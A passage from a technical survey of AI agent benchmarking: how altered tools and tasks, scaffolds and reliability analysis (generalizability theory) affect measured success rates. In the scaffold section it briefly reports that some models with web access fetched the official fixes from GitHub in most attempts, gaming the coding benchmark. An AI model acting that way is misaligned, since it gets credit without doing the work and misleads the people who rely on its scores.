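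| Kimi K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

The averages cover all 12 combinations. Changing the tool interface didn't do the most harm on either benchmark. For the five models with detailed results on both, altered procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, and information missing from the user's request did by far the most on Toolathlon.

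Models with the same original score could lose very different amounts. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both originally scored 64.0 on APEX-Agents, but Qwen's score fell almost three times as much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score on that benchmark but only the seventh-highest after the alterations. A model's loss on one benchmark did not predict its loss on the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.05. The three models with the highest general capability scores (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3) lost less than half as much as the rest on average, but the overall relation between capability and robustness was too weak to distinguish from chance.

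The loss measured for each model is imprecise, mainly because each original score comes from just 25 runs. Hunyuan's 16.0 on Toolathlon is four successes out of 25, and one fewer would have changed its loss from 48% to 31%. The altered scores average over 300 runs, so the 18-point gap between Hunyuan and Qwen on APEX-Agents is unlikely to be luck. It is less certain that the two models were equally good before the alterations. Noise in the losses also pushes the correlation between the benchmarks towards zero, so robustness may carry over between them more than the measured correlation of 0.05 suggests.

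Many of the alterations would also cause a careful person to make mistakes. In one tool error, the agent's list shows `search-code` but the server accepts only `search_code`, so an agent that follows the list exactly will fail. An ordinary renaming would change both the list and the server. The losses therefore partly measure how well agents recover from wrong or incomplete documentation, and shouldn't be read as the effect of harmless rewording. Irrelevant additions are the closest to harmless because they leave all the correct information in place, but on APEX-Agents they reduced success more than missing or false information did.

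For Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues also compared different edits to the tool interface. A false description, such as a claim that a file reader opens only certain types of file, lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points. Removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points, and adding a nonexistent one lowered it by 4.3. Their explanation is that an agent can notice a missing tool and work around it, while a tool with a false description still runs and gives no sign that anything is wrong. That makes sense, but the net loss was four successes in 19 runs for false descriptions and one in 19 for removed tools, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

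Another model's failures fit the explanation better. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the original. In 27 of them, the model's output never mentioned that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and in all 30 it never raised the possibility that the instructions, context or tools had been altered.

### What leading models can absorb

Leading models now handle readable new names and most changes of data format well, and probably long lists of unrelated tools too. They are less reliable when a tool's name reveals little about what it does or when several tools look alike. An agent that can reason at length and retry after an error should correct some of those mistakes, though Qi and colleagues' single-call test doesn't measure how many. False descriptions and corrupted results are harder to recover from, because the agent may never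 see an error that would prompt it to check.

Toolmakers can prevent some of the failures caused by altered tool names if they list an explicit alias beside each name. On 30 tasks with altered names, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 21 times without the aliases and all 30 times when Zheng and colleagues added them.

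## How success varies with the scaffold

The scaffold passes the tool descriptions to the model, returns the tools' output and determines what happens when a step fails. Liu and Han (2026) note in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that popular coding scaffolds get more than two new versions a day, so one month of an agent's record can cover dozens of versions. That record describes a single agent only if success changes little when the scaffold changes and the model stays the same.

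### What a scaffold does during a run

A model retains no information between steps, so before each step the scaffold assembles its entire input: standing instructions, tool definitions, the task, and some or all of the earlier conversation. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) identifies 12 dimensions on which coding scaffolds differ. The table shows some differences between three coding scaffolds, as Liu and Han ran them.

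| | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool definitions, sent at every step | 16,600 tokens | 7,000 tokens | 800 tokens |
| Tools | Command line, file tools | Command line, file tools, search | Command line only |
| When the conversation gets too long | Summarises it | Summarises it and drops old tool output | Ends the run |

A long job can exceed the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. When Qwen3.8-27B attempted 45 hard coding tasks once in each of three scaffolds, 11 runs in mini-SWE-agent failed for this reason, compared with at most one in each of the other two. Qwen also failed most of those 11 tasks in the other scaffolds, so summarizing the earlier text would have saved few of the runs.

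Tool output also takes up space in the context window. Mini-SWE-agent keeps only the beginning and end of any output over 10,000 characters. If a test prints its error message in the middle of a long output, the model won't see the message unless it reruns the test and prints that part.

Some scaffolds let the model recover from a step that would otherwise fail. On a larger set of 447 tasks, Qwen's reply hit the length limit in 52 of the Claude Code runs, and Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't do this, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended with a truncated reply failed.

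The scaffold, or the testing software around it, also decides when to stop a run and what to do with unfinished work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, stopped every run after about 50 minutes and tested whatever code existed by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs, and 65 of them passed. Counting every timeout as a failure would have lowered the model's score by ten percentage points.

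A scaffold can do so much of a task that the choice of model hardly affects the result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which agents download trade records from an unreliable server. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result by itself. On one task, seven models submitted identical data. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four still got a perfect average score, GPT-4o scored 0.4 out of 1, and two scored zero.

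### A new scaffold compared with a rerun

Scores from identical runs differ by several points, so a fair test of a scaffold has to measure how much scores vary when the scaffold stays the same. Liu and Han's study controls for this best. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated each model's run unchanged in at least one of the three. All seven attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted the other 447.

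They also cut off the agents' access to the web. In early runs that allowed it, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts. With web access, a scaffold with a good search tool might have scored well just because it made cheating easier.

Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the hardest tasks, the same as rerunning one scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. Most of these changes cancelled out, so scores moved less. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models, although one sends about twenty times as many instructions as the other. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds running the same model, the data rule out a difference of more than five points.

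In the second pass over the larger set with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which was statistically significant. But all three scaffolds had been within 0.2 points of one another in the first pass, and no difference was significant when Liu and Han combined the two passes.

Two larger differences held up better, one against OpenCode and one in its favor. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode solved 27 of 45 in both passes, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. In the log-odds sum, the scaffold had almost no main effect, but a few combinations of model and scaffold had a substantial interaction. The DeepSeek result would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a scaffold for Qwen.

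Liu and Han suspect that truncated replies caused much of OpenCode's deficit with Qwen. They took 73 tasks on which an OpenCode run had hit the limit on reply length and reran them twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with the higher limit, though the increase could be due to chance. The gain is about 6.5 tasks per pass, or 1.5 points on the full set, so the limit probably explains only part of the gap.

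Scaffolds with equal scores might still be good at different tasks. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) tested four small models in five scaffolds on 413 coding tasks. A Qwen model solved almost the same number of tasks in two of the scaffolds, but dozens in each that it missed in the other. Rerunning the model in the same scaffold could produce the same pattern. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, it changes the results of about 54 of the 413 tasks, or 27 in each direction.

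Repeated runs can separate the two explanations, because a real strength should show up again. Liu and Han found 12 tasks on which exactly one of two scaffolds succeeded in each of two passes. The same scaffold won both times on five of them, and the winner changed on the other seven. When they compared two models this way, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks. These samples are small, but they give no sign that a scaffold reliably wins on its own set of tasks.

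### Comparisons without reruns

Dan and colleagues used more tasks, testing three open models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in the scaffolds mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, but they ran each combination of model and scaffold only once.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points | Spread in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 | 0.25 |
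| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 0.72 |

Moving from Pi to OpenCode cut Kimi K3's failures from 4.0% to 2.3% and Inkling's from 15.9% to 8.4%. In percentage points, the scaffold seems to matter over four times as much for Inkling, because Kimi K3 fails so few tasks that no scaffold could change its score by much. The two effects are much closer in log-odds, and both models' failures fell by more than two-fifths. Kimi K3's improvement is less certain. The two scaffolds produced different outcomes on 23 tasks, with OpenCode doing better on 17, and this was the only significant difference among six comparisons for the two stronger models. Inkling's improvement is too large to be luck, but Dan and colleagues don't identify its cause.

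GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 changed places in Pi, but by only 0.6 points. Inkling came last in every scaffold.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks in three scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands). Within each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. With so few tasks, the study could detect only large effects. The 8-point difference amounts to four tasks, and as the largest of six comparisons, it is the most likely to be partly due to chance.

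A scaffold can influence how an agent fails even when it hardly changes how often it fails. In the same study, each scaffold had its own typical failures, which were the same for both models. OpenCode runs tended to idle until time ran out, while OpenHands runs often failed at checking the work or reached the step limit.

METR asked in February 2026 whether its time horizons were too low because it uses general-purpose scaffolds. It had measured Claude Opus 4.5 in the simple ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 in Triframe, where one copy of the model writes advice before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. METR then measured the same models in Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models.

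Neither specialised scaffold was clearly better than the one it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results at random, Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. These percentages don't measure the size of the difference, so they don't rule out a moderate one.

METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex may be at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, even though no user could reply. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the result.

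### Larger gaps on older leaderboards

The gaps are much larger on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which launched with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Most benchmarks have a specialised scaffold, and some also have results from a generalist scaffold that works across several kinds of task. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialised scaffold is SWE-agent, which gives the model a custom interface for editing code.

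In the leaderboard's results for this benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite these gaps in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* to argue that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model.

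With 50 tasks, a difference of 34 points is more than three times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But this comparison is less balanced than the ones above, because it compares a scaffold built for repairing code with one in which, according to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, the model takes every action by writing Python. The models also date from 2025.

Imperfect connections between software components could account for some of the gaps. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently, and they had to fix many bugs in the software linking scaffolds to models. In *Claw-SWE-bench* (2026), which Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full one.

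Gundlach and colleagues found that some scaffold changes on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard helped every model, while the effect of others depended on the model. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, every model was more accurate and cheaper to run with a scaffold that let it debug its own code than with the generalist scaffold. On GAIA, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialised research scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

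### A swing of four tasks

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also report a large scaffold effect on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They ran three models in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds, with 15 tasks per combination. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by 0.267, and the models' ranking also changed.

A swing of 0.267 is 4 tasks out of 15. If a model had a 50% chance of success whatever the scaffold, its score on 15 tasks would have a standard deviation of

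√(0.5 × 0.5 / 15) = 0.13.

The highest and lowest of four such scores differ by 2.06 standard deviations on average, or 0.27, so chance alone would be expected to produce a swing of the observed size.

This calculation slightly overstates the noise because it treats every run as independent. All four scaffolds faced the same tasks, and some tasks are easy or hard in any scaffold, which makes the scores vary less. But 0.267 is the largest swing among three models. Even if the shared tasks halved the variance, the largest of three swings would average about 0.26 by chance alone. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues describe the noise as similar in size to the effect, and their tests found no significant differences. Scaffolds may well affect success on tau-bench, but this experiment is too noisy to establish that they do.

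### Losing the thread on ARC-AGI-3

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). These scores also depend on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so they are not plain success rates.

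OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the standard setup limited the performance of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

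OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning from one action to the next and summarising the conversation when it grew too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI changed the settings to match those in its own products, but it also stood to benefit from a higher score.

ARC Prize later confirmed the effect on games it doesn't publish in full. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted setup. The adapted runs also cost less at every level. At the highest effort, the cost fell from about $26,100 to $17,300.

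In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and only 17.5% at low reasoning effort. This fits OpenAI's explanation well, because a model that writes its thinking in visible notes loses less when the scaffold discards its private reasoning.

The choice of setup can also reverse a ranking. ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. The standard one tests every model through the same simple interface, while the adapted one is closer to how customers use OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, almost nine points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. In the adapted setup, Fable trailed Astra by 97.72% to 100%, according to ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't list those standard scores.

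### When the scaffold matters most

In most cases where the choice of scaffold had a large effect, one scaffold didn't give the model something it needed or made it work in an unfamiliar way. Production scaffolds for coding mostly avoid these problems, which probably explains why their success rates differ so little in Liu and Han's results.

The scaffold's effect is clearest when the context window fills up. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two versions of one scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first version sent the model the full conversation in order. The second shortened older tool results as the window filled up, and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The window held only 20,480 tokens, and Claude Code's standing instructions and tool definitions would fill about four-fifths of that. The model solved 43 tasks with the first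 version and 72 with the second, an increase of 0.78 in log-odds. Three other models also did better with the second version, without any retuning.

The abstract of *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports that, with a wide context window, the two versions performed about equally on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Managing the context is therefore most valuable on tasks long enough to fill the window, and becomes less valuable as windows grow. Dan and colleagues, for example, gave their models a window of a million tokens. Lewis's experiment can't separate the benefit of shorter tool results from the benefit of help with stalled work, because the same version included both.

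An unfamiliar interface lowers success mainly when training has made a model dependent on a different one. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in a different scaffold, while the versions without this training varied far less. Developers could also benefit from this dependence. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic might train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the two to each other, though they have no direct evidence that this explains Claude Code's strong results.

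In Liu and Han's data, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better with Claude Code than with two other scaffolds. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in three passes with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, stayed within one task of its usual score when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, removed its command line or installed a year-old version of Claude Code.

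Weaker models seem to depend more on their scaffold, but this is partly because stronger models' success rates are already close to 100%. On Liu and Han's larger set, Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1%, a spread of 0.36 in log-odds, and Qwen3.8-27B scored between 70.1% and 79.3%, a spread of 0.49. The two spreads differ far less in log-odds than in percentage points. The 45 hardest tasks are a better test because Opus solved only about 80% of them, which left room for a good scaffold to help. Opus still scored almost the same with all three scaffolds, but 45 tasks are too few to detect a moderate effect.

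This does not always hold. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score fell by more than 35 points at every level of effort when the model lost its earlier reasoning, even though it was one of the strongest available.

### What the scaffold costs

Scaffolds that succeed equally often can differ greatly in how much they cost to run. Vats and Golev found that some used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from a generalist to a specialised scaffold can make it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy in the most extreme cases, a saving they equate to roughly two years of falling prices. They also find that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price and performance than models do.

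The figure of 100 comes from curves showing the best accuracy each scaffold reaches at each price, so the agents being compared may use different models. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that scaffolds built for one benchmark may not do as well on others.

Scaffolds usually differ less in cost than in the number of tokens they use, because each step resends the conversation so far and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Liu and Han found that, for the same model on the same tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest in some cases and three to four times as much in others. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success.

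The scaffold with the shortest instructions isn't always the cheapest. If each step starts with a fixed text of a tokens and adds b tokens to the conversation, then n steps send a total of about

n × a + b × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens to the model. The second part grows with the square of the number of steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took 104 steps on average and added about 1,308 tokens at each, while mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and added 1,037. Taking a as 17,000 tokens for Claude Code and 1,400 for mini-SWE-agent, the formula gives 8.8 million and 10.4 million tokens. Mini-SWE-agent's short instructions saved less than its extra steps added.

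How much a customer can save by changing scaffolds depends on the model. In Dan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and half as many in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to Pi would have saved a customer money with Kimi K3 but almost none with GLM-5.3.

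## Dividing the variation between model, scaffold and task

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing, such as the wording or the scaffold, and kept the rest constant. On a public leaderboard, models, scaffolds and tasks all vary at once. Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much each contributes to the differences in results. Researchers also use it to predict how much a ranking would change with new tasks or another scaffold.

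Generalizability theory comes from research on educational and psychological tests. According to Brennan and Liao's *G Theory References* (2022), most researchers trace it to a 1972 monograph by Lee Cronbach and three co-authors, who did most of the work in the 1960s. An essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner. Older methods put everything except the pupil into one error term. Generalizability theory separates the sources of error, so an exam board can see whether it would gain more from adding questions or examiners.

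### What counts as error

The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, which is what the scores are meant to distinguish. Everything else that varies is a facet. For each facet, the researcher decides which conditions would have been equally acceptable. For example, someone ranking models might accept any scaffold that a competent engineer would use, so an advantage specific to one scaffold would then count as error.

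*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated ratings in which three language models each grade 120 short texts by learners of English, with four wordings of the same instructions and five runs per wording. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agree closely, with a coefficient of 0.91 to 0.94 out of 1. But if any of these models and wordings would have been equally acceptable, the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74. The largest source of error is disagreement between models about which texts are better, and rerunning one model cannot reveal that disagreement.

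The estimates also show that a budget is better used to vary the model and wording than to repeat the same setup. Five runs of one model with one wording raise the reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88. These numbers are only illustrative, because Kishore chose the size of each effect in advance.

A highly reliable score can still be wrong. Kishore also made all three simulated models favour longer texts. Because the models shared this bias, the analysis counted it as a real difference between the texts. Similarly, if some models have memorised a benchmark's solutions, their advantage can look like reliable skill.

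### From effects to variances

Hardy and colleagues' equation, introduced at the start, writes the log-odds of success as a baseline plus effects of the task, model and scaffold and their interactions. Each effect differs from one task, model or scaffold to the next, and its variance measures by how much. If the effects are independent of one another, their variances add up, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains:

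total variance = V(I) + V(M) + V(A) + V(IM) + V(IA) + V(MA) + V(e).

The letter I stands for tasks (or "items"), M for models and A for scaffolds. Two letters together stand for an interaction, and e is the remaining variation, including chance.

If every model has run in every scaffold, simple averages are enough to separate the effects. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, defines the interaction as what remains of a model-scaffold pair's average score after subtracting the overall average, the model's effect and the scaffold's effect. The table applies this, in log-odds, to the earlier example of models X and Y, whose success rates rose from 50% to 71% and from 60% to 62%, respectively, in a new scaffold.

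| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Model Y | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The new scaffold's main effect is a gain of 0.50. The two models have almost the same average, so the model has practically no main effect. Without an interaction, both would score about 0.20 in the old scaffold and 0.70 in the new one. X actually scores 0.20 lower than that in the old scaffold and 0.20 higher in the new one, and the reverse is true of Y.

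Real leaderboards have too many gaps for this method. Hardy and colleagues instead assume that the effects of each kind follow a bell curve centred on zero, and use Bayesian statistics to estimate the width of each curve.

### Effects that cancel out

To see which effects can change a ranking, subtract one model's log-odds from another's on the same task in the same scaffold:

X − Y = difference in model effects + difference in task × model effects + difference in model × scaffold effects.

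The baseline, the task's difficulty, the scaffold's main effect and the task × scaffold interaction are the same for models X and Y, so they cancel out. Interactions that involve the model differ between X and Y, so they remain.

A small tau-bench test by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues has possible examples of both a shift shared by all models and an interaction between model and scaffold. Moving from a scaffold based on structured tool calls to ReAct lowered the log-odds of all three models by similar amounts, between 0.8 and 1.1. Another scaffold widened Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 from one task to three out of 15, which fits an interaction but could easily be chance.

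The main effects of scaffold and task cancel in a comparison between models only if the models face the same conditions. If model X ran in a good scaffold and model Y in a bad one, the difference between the scaffolds becomes part of the gap between the models.

### The reliability formula

For a ranking of models on one benchmark, Hardy and colleagues use

reliability = V(M) / [V(M) + V(IM)/nᵢ + V(MA)/nₐ + V(e)/(nᵢnₐ)].

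The symbols have these meanings:

- V(M) is the variance of the models' general effects, the differences that would remain after averaging over all acceptable tasks and scaffolds.
- V(IM) is the variance of the task × model interaction, which makes some models better at particular tasks.
- V(MA) is the variance of the model × scaffold interaction, which makes some models better in particular scaffolds.
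- V(e) is the variance of the remainder.
- nᵢ is the number of tasks and nₐ the number of scaffolds in which every model attempts them.

The main effects of tasks and scaffolds are absent because they cancel out. In a log-odds model, a run can be treated as succeeding if its log-odds plus a random number from the standard logistic distribution is above zero. V(e) is the variance of that random number, which is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29.

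Reliability ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and their true general effects. If both are normally distributed, the chance that two randomly chosen models are ranked in the wrong order by their measured scores is arccos(√reliability)/π.

Suppose V(M) = 1, V(IM) = 1, V(MA) = 0.5 and V(e) = 3.29. With 100 tasks in one scaffold, the reliability is

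1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033) = 0.65.

The table gives the results for other designs.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.65 | 20% |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.78 | 15% |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.85 | 13% |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 | 15% |

With 100 tasks, almost all the error comes from the model × scaffold interaction, which adding tasks can't reduce. With two scaffolds, going from 100 tasks to an unlimited number raises the reliability only from 0.78 to 0.80. Spreading 100 runs over five scaffolds instead of one raises it from 0.65 to 0.85, even though each scaffold then covers only 20 tasks.

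Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If those models are half as far apart, V(M) falls from 1 to 0.25, and the reliability with 100 tasks and two scaffolds falls from 0.78 to 0.47.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

When the object of measurement is a complete system, differences between scaffolds count as signal, and so does the fit between model and scaffold. The formula becomes

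reliability = S / [S + (V(IM) + V(IA) + V(e))/nᵢ], where S = V(M) + V(A) + V(MA).

If V(A) is 0.5 and V(IA) is 1 in the example, 100 tasks give a reliability of 0.97. All the error now shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

Hardy and colleagues applied both formulas to 29,923 runs from Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering nine benchmarks, 54 models (counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model) and 13 scaffolds. The table gives their median estimates.

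| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Reliability for fixed systems | Reliability for models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| tau-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
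| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairing code | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | Programming contests | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | Research questions | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | Searching the web | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

For fixed systems, reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994, so two randomly chosen systems would appear in the wrong order at most about 8% of the time. For models, reliability ranges from 0.148 to 0.841, and the chance of the wrong order falls from 37% at the lowest reliability to 13% at the highest. An unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability for models by at most 0.10. Reliability for models is lowest on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks, and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45.

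Hardy and colleagues describe the small gain from more tasks as a limit "under the observed scaffold coverage". However, the variance shares in their appendix match the reliabilities for models only if nₐ is 1. The figures therefore appear to describe rankings from a single scaffold, and averaging over several would improve them. If the error from tasks is negligible, a reliability of R in one scaffold becomes

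nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

in n scaffolds. By this formula, a reliability of 0.9 would take two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, eight on SWE-bench Verified Mini and more than 50 on Online-Mind2Web.

The study also estimates inter-scaffold reliability, the correlation between the models' scores in two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same tasks:

[V(M) + V(IM)/nᵢ] / [V(M) + V(IM)/nᵢ + V(MA) + V(e)/nᵢ].

The task × model interaction counts as agreement here, because a model that happens to suit the chosen tasks will benefit in both scaffolds. Estimated agreement ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. If scores are normally distributed, two randomly chosen models would reverse order between scaffolds 45% of the time at the lowest estimate, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 18% of the time at the highest.

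### Predicting a success rate instead of a rank

A customer may also want to know how often an agent will succeed, which depends on how hard the tasks are. The reliability of a score used for that purpose is called absolute reliability, and its formula adds the effects that cancel out of a ranking:

V(M) / [V(M) + (V(I) + V(IM))/nᵢ + (V(A) + V(MA))/nₐ + (V(IA) + V(e))/(nᵢnₐ)].

With the values above and V(I) = 5, 100 tasks in two scaffolds give an absolute reliability of 0.63, compared with 0.78 for ranking. Most of the difference comes from the scaffold's main effect, which doesn't shrink as tasks are added.

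Absolute reliability can never be higher than reliability for ranking. In Hardy and colleagues' data it was lower on all nine benchmarks, and on several it stayed near zero no matter how many tasks they assumed. They conclude that these benchmarks can't support reliable absolute scores. This is a more serious problem than an unstable ranking if a score is supposed to predict how often an agent will succeed.

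### Strengths on particular tasks

Hardy and colleagues also analysed all nine benchmarks together to separate general differences between models from strengths on particular benchmarks. The table gives the standard deviation of each effect in log-odds, its 95% interval and its average share of the total variance.

| Effect | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
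| Benchmark | 2.45 | 1.39 to 4.21 | 29.9% |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 | 29.7% |
| Task × scaffold | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 | 5.5% |
| Task × model | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 | 4.0% |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 | 4.0% |
| Model | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 | 3.2% |
| Benchmark × scaffold | 0.69 | 0.06 to 1.43 | 3.1% |
| Benchmark × model × scaffold | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.79 | 1.6% |
| Benchmark × model | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.80 | 1.5% |
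| Model × scaffold | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 | 0.8% |
| Remainder | 1.81 | Fixed | 16.8% |

The choice of model matters even though it accounts for only 3.2% of the variation. On a task that an average model solves half the time, a model one standard deviation better would succeed 69% of the time. The model's share is small because the tasks range from very easy to almost impossible, but these differences in difficulty cancel out when models are compared on the same tasks.

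The interactions with individual tasks are a bigger obstacle to choosing an agent, because both are larger than the corresponding main effects. For a given task and scaffold, only about 29% of the variance in models' underlying log-odds of success comes from their general effects (0.78² out of 0.78² + 0.88² + 0.52² + 0.55² + 0.36²). The rest comes from how well each model suits that benchmark, task and scaffold. Hardy and colleagues conclude that developers should ideally choose a model and scaffold for each task, but they would need to know in advance what each task demands.

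The evidence for the task × scaffold interaction is stronger than for the task × model interaction. Many models attempt the same task in the same scaffold, so an effect they share can be distinguished from chance. But each model attempts a task in at most two or three scaffolds, and about a third of the combinations of task and model have only one result. The estimated size of the task × model interaction also depends on the method. When Hardy and colleagues fitted the same equation with a standard non-Bayesian method, the task × model share fell from 4.0% to 0.4%, while the task × scaffold share hardly changed, at 5.2%. They prefer the Bayesian estimate because the other method can push small effects to zero when data are sparse.

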